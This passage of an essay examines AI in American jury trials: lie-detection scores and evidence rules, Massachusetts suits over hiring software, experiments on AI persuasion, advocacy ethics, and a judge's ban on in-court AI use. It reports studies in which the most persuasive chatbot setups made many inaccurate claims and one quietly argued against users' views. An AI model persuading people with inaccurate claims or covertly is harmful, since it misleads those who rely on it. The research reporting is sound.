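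In federal courts, a program's lie score would normally have to meet Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert testimony. The side offering the score must show that the evidence will probably help the jury, and that it rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Judges often ask whether anyone has tested the method, how often it is wrong, and whether specialists accept it. A seller's internal test would be weak evidence of reliability, particularly if the program had never been tested on depositions.

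Even an otherwise admissible score could mislead jurors. If they hear that a tool is 70 percent accurate, they may conclude that a flagged answer is 70 percent likely to be a lie, when the likelihood in the example was 37 percent. A judge can exclude the score for this reason alone if the risk is serious enough.

A proposed Rule 707 would require machine output offered without an expert witness to meet the same standard of reliability as expert testimony, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. (The military ban in Scheffer's case, also called Rule 707, is unrelated.) The proposed rule would make little difference to a lie score presented by an expert, but it would stop a lawyer from avoiding Rule 702 by offering the printout alone. The federal judiciary published the draft for comment in August 2025. New rules of evidence need the Supreme Court's approval, and Congress can block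 them, so on the usual timetable this one could not take effect before December 2027.

These rules apply to what a party puts before the court, so a lawyer can still use a lie score privately when preparing questions. Jonathan Sherman, a lawyer who has used TruthOrLie to prepare witnesses, told Bloomberg Government that he would tell the other side about the tool and offer it to them as well. A contradiction check hardly raises an admissibility question, because the lawyer can offer the underlying email as evidence without mentioning the software.

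### When a hiring tool counts as a lie detector

In cases about job interviews, courts have been considering what makes software a lie detector. Massachusetts forbids employers to make a lie detector test a condition of employment and requires job applications to include a notice of the ban. The law covers any "device, mechanism, instrument or written examination" used to detect deception, so it can apply to software that did not exist when the law was written.

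Several lawsuits concern HireVue, whose software analyses video interviews. Brendan Baker, who applied for a job at the pharmacy chain CVS in 2021, sued after CVS used the software in his interview. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, HireVue had apparently promoted its product as able to help with "lie detection" and to "screen out embellishers". Morgan Lewis' *Class Action Litigation over Massachusetts Lie Detector Statute Surges* (2025) reports that a federal district court found that a video-interview technology for screening applicants met the Massachusetts statute's definition of a lie detector.

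JPMorgan Chase did better in a case over the same software. In October 2025, Judge Brian Murphy dismissed a rejected applicant's claim for failing to adequately allege that the bank used the tool "for the purpose of" lie detection, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Scores Dismissal of Job Seeker’s AI Lie Detector Claims* (2025). It was not enough that the interviews could serve as lie detector tests. The applicant's separate claim about the missing notice survived, according to Fisher Phillips' *When Is AI Use in Massachusetts Illegal Lie Detection?*.

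Another judge in the same federal district let a similar case proceed in February 2026. The applicant alleged that Amazon used its online assessment to spot "suspicious behavior" such as plagiarism and fabrication, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Unable to Slip Job-Seeker's Lie Detector AI Claims* (2026). The two decisions may be compatible, since a company that looks for fabrication is easier to accuse of trying to detect lies. The JPMorgan case has reached the region's federal appeals court. At a hearing on 28 July 2026, the judges appeared doubtful that the bank's tool was a lie detector test (Cullen, 2026, *1st Circ. Skeptical That JPMorgan AI Tool Broke Mass. Law*). The court does not seem to have ruled yet.

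Under a test based on purpose, the same program, with the same error rate, can be legal for an employer who wants to measure communication skills and illegal for one who wants to catch liars. TruthOrLie's customers would have trouble claiming an innocent purpose. One early user, the head of NextPhase.ai, told Bloomberg Government that he uses it to evaluate job candidates, which would be risky in Massachusetts. The state's law protects only employees and job applicants, so it does not stop a lawyer from running the program on a witness.

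## AI-tailored persuasion and how far it moves people

Once a trial has begun, a lawyer can influence the jury only through how they present the case. AI can write many versions of an argument, make pictures and video to go with it, and help test which version people find most convincing.

### Writing many versions and keeping the best

Trial lawyers usually build a case around a theme, a short statement of what the dispute is about that they repeat from voir dire to closing argument. In *Using Technology to Create a Persuasive and Compelling Story for All Jurors*, Thomas (2026), who represents injured plaintiffs, uses a language model to test whether a theme is clear. If the model's explanation of the case is confusing, the theory behind the case probably needs work. Thomas also recommends having a model write several analogies for the same fact, look for where each breaks down, and put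 the best one in simpler words.

Suppose a hospital's nurses failed to check on a patient overnight, and the patient's lawyer asks an AI model for analogies. The output might compare the nurses to a lifeguard who leaves the chair, or to a driver who ignores a warning light. If the lawyer then asks how the defence would reply, the output might include the objection that a lifeguard watches one pool, while the nurses had thirty rooms. The lawyer can then use the driver analogy or prepare an answer to the objection.

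The team then tests the versions on people or simulated jurors. *JuryBall*, a 2024 book and app by three trial lawyers, recommends testing arguments on hundreds of people. According to Rabb, different groups hear different versions until the strongest emerges. Online participants cost less than $60 each for about an hour, so a panel of 1,200, the largest Rabb mentions, costs less than $72,000.

Large panels help lawyers choose the more persuasive closing argument. Suppose one version would win over 50 percent of potential jurors and another 55 percent. A lawyer who plays each version to twelve people and keeps the one with more votes, tossing a coin after a tie, will keep the better one only about 60 percent of the time. With 600 people per version, the figure is about 96 percent. Simulated jurors make such tests cheaper, but they may prefer a closing that real people would not.

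Finally, the team can fit the argument to the seated jury. It might give a model the jurors' questionnaire answers and ask which theme to open with, or rehearse on simulations of those jurors, as ExposeIQ's JuryFit allows. But all twelve jurors hear the same closing argument. If a theme raises six jurors' chances of favouring the client from 50 to 55 percent and lowers the other six from 50 to 45, the chance of a majority on the first ballot stays at 39 percent. Thomas therefore advises lawyers to replace any analogy that depends on a narrow cultural or professional reference. Most jury tailoring may consist of such replacements, which are much less sinister than secret messages written for each juror.

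### AI-made pictures and video

In one of Thomas's cases, Claude analysed a long medical chart, identified missing assessments and monitoring, and combined the gaps into a single picture of where care lapsed. The other side can check that picture against the chart. An AI-made reconstruction of a car crash is harder to check because the software has to fill in details nobody recorded, such as exactly where a pedestrian was looking, and in the finished video these guesses look as certain as the measurements.

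Pictures can also make a claim seem truer without providing evidence for it. The Jury Expert, a publication on trial advocacy, describes an experiment in which people judged trivia claims, such as whether macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches. They were more likely to believe a claim when they saw a related photo. In later research, the effect lasted up to two days. Jurors know far more about their case than most people know about such trivia, so the effect may be smaller in court. But a lawyer can now illustrate any sentence in a closing argument for almost nothing.

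The best-known AI video in an American court was shown to a judge rather than a jury. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, an Army veteran, in a road-rage incident in Chandler, Arizona, in 2021. At the sentencing hearing on 1 May 2025, Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI version of him addressed the court and Horcasitas. *Why a US court allowed a dead man to deliver his own* (Metzger and Kirchengast, 2025) reports that the family had struggled to find the right words for a victim impact statement, which tells a judge how a crime affected people. Pelkey's sister wrote the script (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025), and the video opened by explaining that it was an AI recreation (OPB, *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses*, 2025).

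In the video, Pelkey's AI likeness spoke of forgiveness. Judge Todd Lang responded, "I felt like that was genuine", and said the forgiveness reflected the character he had heard about that day. ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* reports that Lang imposed a sentence a year longer than prosecutors had requested. Lang knew the video was made with AI, yet he seems to have taken words written by Pelkey's sister as a sign of what Pelkey himself was like.

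The longer sentence is poor evidence that the video worked. The video's message would, if anything, favour leniency. Ten people also spoke for Pelkey before it played, and nearly 50 sent written statements, according to Martinson (2025) in *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*. In general, such statements do not seem to have much effect on sentences. Kahhale, Hackel and Zaki, in *Balancing Emotional Scales*, examined 918,152 sentencing observations and found that introducing victim impact statements had not changed sentences for violent crimes.

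### What lawyers and insurers say about verdicts

The main success story in *JuryBall* is a child sexual abuse case in New Mexico in which the defence offered $15 million to settle. Tests on online mock juries suggested that even a poor result at trial would bring at least $77 million, so the lawyers went to trial and won $485 million. Insurers also believe these methods work. Brian McCarthy, who runs a group of insurance companies in Florida, told Rabb that AI helps plaintiffs' lawyers use "reptile" tactics, which aim to provoke revulsion at a defendant or an insurer.

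The New Mexico case is good evidence that the lawyers were right to turn down $15 million but, as with the Harrisburg Seven trial, much weaker evidence that the method changed the outcome. The case appears in a book that promotes the method, and such a book would be unlikely to feature a lawyer who tested a case carefully and lost. The mock jurors were also people, so the result provides little evidence about AI.

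National figures don't settle the question either. "Nuclear" verdicts, the industry's name for extremely large awards, rose 40.7 percent in a year, according to *Nuclear Verdicts Go Boom, Increase 40.7% in 2025* (Hemenway, 2026). AI use rose over the same period, but many other things may have too. *Nuclear verdict threat fueled by insurance industry inertia, panel warns* (Snape, 2026) describes an industry event where senior insurance executives blamed their own side's outdated defence tactics.

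AI can also raise a firm's average verdict without persuading anybody. PYMNTS's *AI Is Making Litigation Profitable at Smaller Claim Sizes* (2026) reports that plaintiffs' firms use it to find the cases most likely to bring a large award. Suppose juries would award $1 million in half of a firm's cases and $3 million in the other half. If the firm tries both kinds equally often, its average verdict is $2 million. If software helps it try only the larger ones, the average rises to $3 million, even though no jury decides differently.

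Firms are investing heavily anyway. Morgan & Morgan plans to spend $1 billion on an AI platform in the coming years, according to Insurance Journal's *Morgan & Morgan Plans to Spend $1B on AI Platform* (2026). The platform could pay for itself by saving lawyers' time, regardless of its effect on juries.

### GPT-4 with and without personal data

Controlled experiments give better evidence of what AI adds to an argument. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold short online debates with either another person or GPT-4, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The researchers assigned the sides at random. In half the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to use these details to be more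 persuasive.

Participants rated their agreement with the statement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The table compares each kind of opponent with a human opponent who had no personal data about the participant.

| Opponent | Odds of the participant agreeing more with the opponent | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | 81 percent higher | Yes |
| GPT-4 without personal data | 22 percent higher | No |
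| Human with personal data | 16 percent lower | No |

Odds 81 percent higher mean that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human about 64 percent of the time when the two differed in persuasiveness (1.81 ÷ 2.81). People often conclude from this result that the personal data gave GPT-4 its advantage. The original paper encouraged that reading by reporting that GPT-4 did significantly better with the data than without it.

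That comparison contained a calculation error. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* that the odds were 49 percent higher with the data, with a plausible range from 3 percent lower to 128 percent higher. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than ordinary people, but not that the data made it more persuasive.

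Other research supports tailoring. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that ChatGPT's marketing, political and health messages were effective when they matched people's psychological traits, such as personality. Neither experiment was large enough to measure a small effect precisely.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

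Personalisation added only 0.43 points to the persuasive effect on average, and no method of personalising added more than one point in any of the experiments. The methods were giving the model a participant's own explanation of their view, training it on personalised conversations, and having it choose replies using nine facts about the person, such as age and party. By comparison, telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Two techniques with strong reputations, moral reframing (recasting an argument in terms of the listener's values) and deep canvassing (listening and sharing personal stories), did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

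One of the experiments closely resembles how a trial team tests closings. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a separate model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for openly available models, but only about 0.6 for commercial models. The commercial models' drafts may have been too similar for the choice to matter much, and a lawyer who tests twelve closings from the same chatbot could have the same problem.

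Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made accurate claims 62 percent of the time when the researchers told it to stress information, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate. The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more convincing. Models that made more claims also made more mistakes. In a trial, those mistakes could help the opposing side, which can check each claim against the record.

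### Against debaters and fundraisers

Lawyers are more skilled at persuasion than the average person online, so it is fairer to compare AI with experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared it with elite debaters, including four world champions, and with professional canvassers. The debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses. All conversations were in text, and participants did not know whether they were talking to a person. The table gives each group's effect on a 100-point scale and AI's lead over that group.

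| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters came mostly from speed. Debaters took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at a human pace, it only tied with the debaters. The number of checkable claims predicted how persuasive a conversation was, and participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

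A lawyer who reads an AI-written closing aloud doesn't gain this speed. At 150 words a minute, half an hour of speech is 4,500 words, more than twice what the AI wrote in a typical conversation. That already leaves room for plenty of facts, and adding more may not help. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied AI conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Asking the AI for short replies halved its word count and cut its claims by about a third without detectably weakening the effect, but removing the facts did weaken it.

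### What researchers have tested on mock jurors

There seems to be no published experiment in which mock jurors heard the same case argued with and without AI's help. Researchers have used mock jurors to study other questions about AI. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide the blame for harm involving an AI system, and a third assigned some of it to the AI. *Report on Findings from a Comparison of AI-Assisted and Conventional Jury Trials* (Gikay and Guilfoyne) studied whether software that brings up exhibits on a spoken command makes trials more efficient.

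In *Hypothetical Courtroom*, participants read about a trial involving a psychopathic defendant and became less confident in an expert witness when they learned that the expert had used AI. Lawyers who disclose AI help might lose jurors' confidence too, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. People may expect an expert witness to do their own thinking but care less about who drafted a political message. It is unclear whether a closing argument is more like expert testimony or a political message.

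### How a courtroom differs from a chat

A chatbot can answer a person's objections as they raise them, but jurors can't voice theirs during a closing argument. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word written message. The message still moved people by about seven points, compared with seeing no argument. A jury will hear a closing with or without AI's help, so the relevant figure is how much more persuasive the AI-assisted closing is than the one the lawyer would have given anyway.

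Jurors also hear the other side. In most persuasion experiments, nobody points out what the chatbot left out or got wrong. At trial, the opposing lawyer has good reason to do so, and may have used AI to prepare the reply. But the plaintiff's lawyer usually speaks last, so a misleading claim in those final remarks may go unanswered.

By the end of a trial, jurors know a great deal about the dispute. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead over people in persuasion was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Days of testimony should therefore make jurors harder to sway with a clever closing argument, at least when the evidence is clear.

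A juror has sworn to decide the case on the evidence, and the verdict will affect someone's money or freedom, whereas a survey answer affects nobody. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. AI did raise the share of people who signed a real petition by more than ten percentage points, and in the 2026 study it persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity than canvassers did. So AI can influence actions as well as opinions, but a verdict takes far more thought than giving away a few pence.

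In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of a conversation's effect remained after a month, and in the 2026 study most of the effect was gone after five to ten months. The effect of an opening statement may fade during a long trial, but closing arguments come just before the jurors vote, so fading does little to protect jurors from them.

A jury may be easier to persuade than the public because jurors hear open argument about the question they must decide. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday tasks. For some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, this had shifted support for a specific proposal by about one percentage point, a change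 too small to distinguish from chance. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued the point shifted support by 21 percentage points.

The quiet chatbot rarely had a chance to raise the topic, and 40 percent of the people assigned to it never saw the topic mentioned. Jurors, however, have to sit through a lawyer's whole argument. In this respect a courtroom is more like the open conversation than everyday chatbot use, so the experiment's reassuring result does not carry over to juries.

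### Twelve jurors and a five-point gain

A modest effect on each juror can change which side most of the jury favours. Suppose that twelve jurors decide independently and each has a 50 percent chance of favouring the plaintiff. The chance that at least seven favour the plaintiff is then 39 percent. If a better closing raises each juror's chance to 55 percent, the chance of at least seven rises to 53 percent. The table also gives the chance of nine votes, which is enough for a civil verdict in some states.

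| Each juror's chance of favouring the plaintiff | At least seven of twelve on the first ballot | At least nine of twelve |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 39 percent | 7 percent |
| 50.4 percent | 40 percent | 8 percent |
| 55 percent | 53 percent | 13 percent |
| 60 percent | 67 percent | 23 percent |

The second row shows the possible effect of personalisation if its 0.43 points on the agreement scale meant 0.43 percentage points in each juror's chance of favouring the plaintiff. The conversion is rough, but it suggests that tailoring to individuals would rarely change a result. The five-point gain is close to AI's lead over elite debaters, so it is a generous guess for a lawyer who already argues well.

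The gain also depends on the case being close. If the evidence is so weak that each juror has a 20 percent chance of favouring the plaintiff, raising that chance to 25 percent increases the probability of at least seven votes only from 0.4 percent to 1.4 percent.

Real jurors' votes are correlated because they have all watched the same witnesses. Suppose the testimony goes badly for the plaintiff in half of such trials, leaving each juror with a 40 percent chance of favouring the plaintiff, and goes well in the other half, leaving each with a 60 percent chance. The same five-point gain then raises the chance of at least seven votes for the plaintiff from 41 to 52 percent, an increase of 11 points instead of the 14 for independent jurors. A better argument adds less as the evidence pushes the jurors more strongly in the same direction.

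Deliberation could shrink or increase the effect. A juror who remembers testimony that contradicts the closing argument could undo its effect on several others. But jurors who like a theme can also repeat it to the rest, which is partly why lawyers want short, memorable themes. The side that leads on the first ballot nearly always wins, so persuasion before deliberation probably affects many verdicts.

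The effect of deliberation is clearer for a defence lawyer who hopes for a hung jury. If each juror's chance of favouring acquittal rises from 5 to 10 percent, the chance that at least one of the twelve favours it on the first ballot increases from 46 to 72 percent. Most of that gain would disappear during deliberation, because juries usually convict even when one or two members start out for acquittal.

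Researchers could directly measure AI's effect on both jurors' individual votes and their deliberations. In *Stranger Rape or Impromptu Consensual Sex*, 13 mock juries of twelve people watched the same reconstructed trial, voted individually, and then tried to reach a unanimous verdict. An experiment on AI could follow the same plan, with some juries hearing the lawyer's own closing and others an AI-assisted one. It would need about 195 juries for each closing, or nearly 4,700 people in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in first-ballot majorities from 39 to 53 percent.

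## What the rules of advocacy allow when addressing a jury

A lawyer who uses AI to prepare an argument must follow the same rules as one who writes it alone. Some are rules of professional conduct, which disciplinary bodies enforce, usually long after the trial. The others are rules of evidence and court decisions about proper argument, which the judge applies during the trial, mostly when the other side objects.

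### Staying truthful and within the evidence

Model Rule 3.3 forbids lawyers to knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court, or to offer evidence they know is false. Lawyers who later learn that they misstated a material fact must correct it. Rule 4.1 bars false statements of material fact or law to others, such as an opponent in settlement talks. Lawyers have some freedom to bluff about what a claim is worth, but one who tells an insurer that a simulated jury favoured the client nine times out of ten, when the real figure was six, has probably broken Rule 4.1.

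The word "knowingly" matters when a chatbot supplies the facts, because a lawyer who repeats a chatbot's error without checking it does not know that it is false. The most persuasive chatbots in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues often got facts wrong. An official comment on Rule 3.3 partly addresses this problem: lawyers who assert something as within their own knowledge must know it is true, or believe so after a reasonably diligent inquiry.

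Rule 8.4(c) prohibits dishonesty, fraud, deceit and misrepresentation, and a comment on Rule 4.1 warns that a partly true but misleading statement can be a misrepresentation. Trial lawyers still have wide latitude to lead jurors towards a conclusion the lawyers themselves doubt, especially when defending someone accused of a crime. Justice Byron White wrote in *United States v. Wade* (1967) that defence counsel will normally try to confuse a witness if they can, even a truthful one. If a client has privately admitted being at the scene, his lawyer may still point out that the eyewitness was not wearing her glasses, because the prosecution has to prove its case and the missing glasses weaken that proof.

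Under Rule 3.4(e), lawyers at trial may not refer to anything that they do not reasonably believe is relevant or that admissible evidence will not support. They also may not give a personal opinion on whether a witness is truthful or a defendant is guilty. Personally backing a witness is known as vouching. The Supreme Court warned in *United States v. Young* (1985) that when a prosecutor gives such opinions, jurors may think the prosecutor knows of other evidence, or may trust the government's judgment over their own. The Court nonetheless held that the prosecutor's remarks in that case were not serious enough to overturn the conviction. The defence had not objected, and its lawyer had provoked the remarks by attacking the prosecutors' honesty.

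### Who answers for the software

Under Rule 1.1, lawyers must be competent, and an official comment adds that they should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. Rule 5.3 requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the non-lawyers they supervise, including outside help such as trial consultants, act in keeping with the lawyers' own duties.

The American Bar Association's ethics committee applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, and how much of its output they must check depends on the tool and the task. They need the client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a program that learns from what users type. They must also consult the client when a tool's output will influence a significant decision, and the committee's example was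 jury selection. A lawyer who plans to use a language model's ranking of prospective jurors to choose strikes should therefore discuss this with the client first. It is less clear whether choosing a theme for closing argument is significant enough to require the same conversation.

Opinion 517, on discriminatory strikes, seems to be the committee's only later opinion that touches on AI. ABA Journal's *As AI transforms the landscape, the ABA provides trusted guidance* reports that the ABA expects to update its guidance as AI tools develop.

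According to the Alabama State Bar, AI creates no new ethical duties and only puts old ones in a new setting. California updated its guidance in May 2026 to cover AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. According to NetForLawyers, a site that tracks such guidance, the update emphasises that lawyers cannot delegate legal judgment to agents. The New York State Bar Association approved 96 pages of guidance in October. Its *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) include separate guidelines on candour, on supervising vendors and automated systems, and on agents, but none devoted to persuading jurors.

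A proposed Florida opinion comes closer to trial work. Robert (2026) reports in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* that, under the proposal, AI agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything that requires a lawyer's own judgment. A Florida Bar committee is due to vote on it in December 2026, and a final vote would probably follow in the spring. The proposal clearly covers an agent that questions a witness, but it is less clear whether it covers a lawyer who asks only the questions an agent has suggested.

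A New York City Bar committee wants a national AI framework written into the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. Without one, a trial team working in several states has to check each state's guidance.

### When true evidence is unfair

Under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which most states have copied in some form, a judge may exclude even honest, relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, or of confusing or misleading the jury, substantially outweighs its value as proof. Prejudice is unfair when it pushes jurors to decide on an improper basis, often an emotional one. Harm to one side is not enough, because all evidence that helps one side hurts the other.

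In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court weighed the value of evidence as proof against the risk that it would unfairly prejudice jurors. The government accused Johnny Lynn Old Chief of possessing a gun after a felony conviction. He offered to admit the conviction so that jurors would not hear that it was for an assault causing serious injury, but the trial judge let the prosecution tell them anyway. The Supreme Court held that this was a mistake, because the name of the crime added almost nothing to the proof and invited jurors to convict him for being violent. The Court also said that prosecutors may generally choose their own evidence, since a vivid story is a legitimate way to prove a case.

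A Washington judge weighed similar dangers in a 2024 murder case, *State v. Puloka*. The defence wanted to show the jury a phone video that an expert had sharpened with AI software, which added detail the phone never recorded. The judge excluded the enhanced version, partly because it might confuse the issues and muddle the eyewitness testimony, but the original recording remained available. An AI reconstruction of a car crash could face the same objection.

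Rule 403 covers evidence, and a closing argument is not evidence. Judges control arguments through separate limits that courts have developed case by case.

### "Imagine it was you"

Lawyers may not ask jurors to put themselves in a party's place, for instance by asking how much money they would want for the same injury. Courts call this a golden rule argument, after the principle of treating others as you would want to be treated. Courts ban it because jurors who imagine themselves as the victim stop being neutral.

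Courts disagree about whether a lawyer arguing fault may ask jurors what they would have done in a party's position. Some federal appeal courts have allowed it because jurors have to judge whether somebody behaved reasonably. The appeal court in Washington, D.C., refused to make an exception for fault in *Caudle v. District of Columbia* (2013). Police officers had won a retaliation claim after their lawyer asked jurors to imagine being in the officers' position, and the court ordered a new trial.

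The ban is easy to get around. A lawyer who cannot say "imagine you were lying in that hospital bed" can say that nobody should lie in a hospital bed wondering whether anyone will come, and most listeners will picture themselves there. A language model can write twenty permitted sentences like this in a few seconds, and software that tests them will select whichever moves people most.

Lawyers also may not appeal to jurors' racial or religious hostility, and prosecutors may not invite jurors to treat a defendant's silence at trial as evidence of guilt. An improper remark does not always lead to a new trial. In *Darden v. Wainwright* (1986), a death penalty case, the prosecutor called the defendant an animal during closing argument. The Supreme Court condemned the argument but upheld the conviction because the argument had not made the whole trial unfair.

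### The reptile dispute

The longest-running fight over emotional argument in civil trials is about the method that some insurers now say AI has strengthened. It comes from *Reptile* (2009), a manual by the trial consultant David Ball and the plaintiffs' lawyer Don Keenan. The method draws on an old theory that the human brain has a primitive core, inherited from reptiles, which takes over when it senses danger. *Reptile* argues that lawyers can trigger this response and win jurors over by showing that the defendant endangered the whole community.

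Neuroscientists have rejected the theory, but the courtroom method does not depend on it. In the hospital case, the patient's lawyer would begin at the depositions by asking a nursing manager to agree that a hospital must never needlessly endanger its patients. Refusing would make the manager look callous, while agreeing would let the lawyer show that the nurses broke an accepted rule when they skipped the overnight checks. In the closing argument, the lawyer would tell jurors that anyone's parent could be in the next bed and that their verdict decides what the town will accept.

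Defence lawyers mainly object that the appeal is a golden rule argument in disguise, because jurors who protect their community are protecting themselves, and that it replaces the legal standard. The test for negligence is whether the hospital took reasonable care, and a nurse with thirty rooms can be reasonable without checking each one every fifteen minutes. A rule against "needless" danger makes any precaution the hospital could have taken sound compulsory.

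Plaintiffs' lawyers reply that jurors have to consider danger to decide negligence, because how much care is reasonable depends on how likely an injury was and how bad it could have been. They also point out that juries have long acted as the conscience of the community, and that defence lawyers appeal to fear too when they suggest that large awards will drive doctors away or raise insurance premiums.

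Each side seems to be right about a different part of the trial. The danger to other patients helps show whether the nurses' conduct was reasonable, but it has little to do with how much money would compensate this patient. The same sentence can therefore be fair in an argument about fault and unfair in one about damages.

Many trial judges refuse to ban "reptile theory" in advance, because a request to exclude it does not identify specific things the other lawyer will say. They rule on particular questions and remarks as they arise, so a prompt objection is important. In *Regalado v. Callaghan* (2016), a California appeal court held that a lawyer had improperly told jurors that their verdict would help keep the community safe. The verdict stood because the defence had not objected at the time.

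### A lie score and a chosen theme

Suppose the patient's lawyer has run the nurse's deposition through a lie detection program, which marked several answers as deceptive. The lawyer has also used juror profiles to choose an analogy for the closing. The table shows how a judge would usually treat statements the lawyer might make, assuming the patient's chart is in evidence.

| What the lawyer tells the jury | Usual result | Reason |
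|---|---|---|
| The chart shows no check between midnight and five. | Allowed | It describes the evidence. |
| The nurse's account does not fit the chart, so you should not believe her. | Allowed | It draws a conclusion from the evidence. |
| I know she is lying. | Improper | It gives the lawyer's personal opinion. |
| Our software rated her answers deceptive. | Improper | It relies on something outside the evidence. |
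| Eight out of ten simulated jurors sided with my client. | Improper | It relies on something outside the evidence. |
| Imagine it was you in that bed. | Improper in most courts | It asks jurors to take a party's place. |
| She was like a driver who ignores a warning light. | Allowed | It is a fair comparison, however the lawyer chose it. |

Courts usually exclude scores from lie-detection software, so a lawyer who mentions one in a closing argument is referring to something that no admissible evidence supports. Asking a witness "Would it surprise you that a program found that answer deceptive?" is no better, because jurors hear the result whatever the witness replies. The judge can tell them to disregard it, but they may find it hard to forget.

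If the score only prompts the lawyer to look more closely at the chart, and the chart contradicts the nurse, the lawyer can argue from that contradiction without mentioning the program.

The comparison in the last row of the table would be equally proper whether the lawyer thought of it or software picked it from forty candidates because two jurors drove trucks for a living.

### An assistant that suggests the words

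Software that follows the live transcript could also suggest the next question or a reply to an objection while the lawyer is speaking. Lawyers already get such help from colleagues, who may pass notes across the table, and from consultants watching the jurors, who may suggest moving on. But a colleague usually knows the case and has some idea whether the suggestion is true.

At a November 2026 hearing in Illinois, federal judge Nancy Rosenstengel noticed that a lawyer, Tom Applewhite, kept typing on his phone before he answered her. He represented Darren Huffman, who had sued U.S. Steel, alleging that the company failed to accommodate his disability and retaliated against him for suing. Applewhite first said he was "just writing notes" into a system that pulled up his record, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Lawyer Caught Reading AI Answers Off His Phone*. When she asked whether he was using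 AI, he readily said yes. EconoTimes' *Illinois Judge Bars Lawyers From Using AI While Presenting Arguments* (2026) reports that he described an offline system that drew on ten years of case records. She told him to argue the case himself, but he went on using it.

*Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom* (Davis, 2026) reports that Rosenstengel's order of 30 November described Applewhite as "almost entirely dependent" on AI to address the court. She saw no sign that he had considered whether the answers were accurate or served his client. Huffman lost, though the judge said the AI had not affected her ruling. She did not punish Applewhite, who told Reuters that he had used AI responsibly.

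A US judge changed her courtroom's guidelines to state what she had thought "went without saying". Lawyers and people representing themselves may not use AI "when presenting an argument before the Court or during trial", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US judge bars use of AI in her courtroom* (2026). A footnote in the order gives instructions to any AI agent that reads it. In Reason's *Judge's Opinion Gives Instructions to "Any AI Agent Reading This Order"* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh thought it unclear whether the footnote would change how any program behaves.

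No jury was present at the hearing, but the words "during trial" extend the ban to jury trials. Its scope is otherwise less clear. Read literally, the ban might stop a defence lawyer from using software to count the questions a prosecutor asks Black and white prospective jurors, or even stop a lawyer from searching the day's transcript overnight. The UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) notes that many court orders fail to distinguish generative AI from AI in general, which has ranked results in legal research databases for decades.

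The ban would not affect a lawyer who had AI write the closing argument the night before, then checked and memorized it. Rosenstengel objected to a lawyer who had stopped exercising judgment in front of her. Her order does not address a lawyer who exercises a great deal of judgment in fitting an AI-written argument to twelve particular jurors.

Other courts have taken different positions, and most of their orders concern written filings. The UNC Law Library describes orders that require lawyers to disclose AI use or verify everything they file. Many cite Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which covers the papers lawyers present to a court, not what they say to a jury. The Illinois Supreme Court expressly permits AI in the state's courts, with safeguards, while the chief justice of the Texas Supreme Court has said his court will discuss a complete ban.

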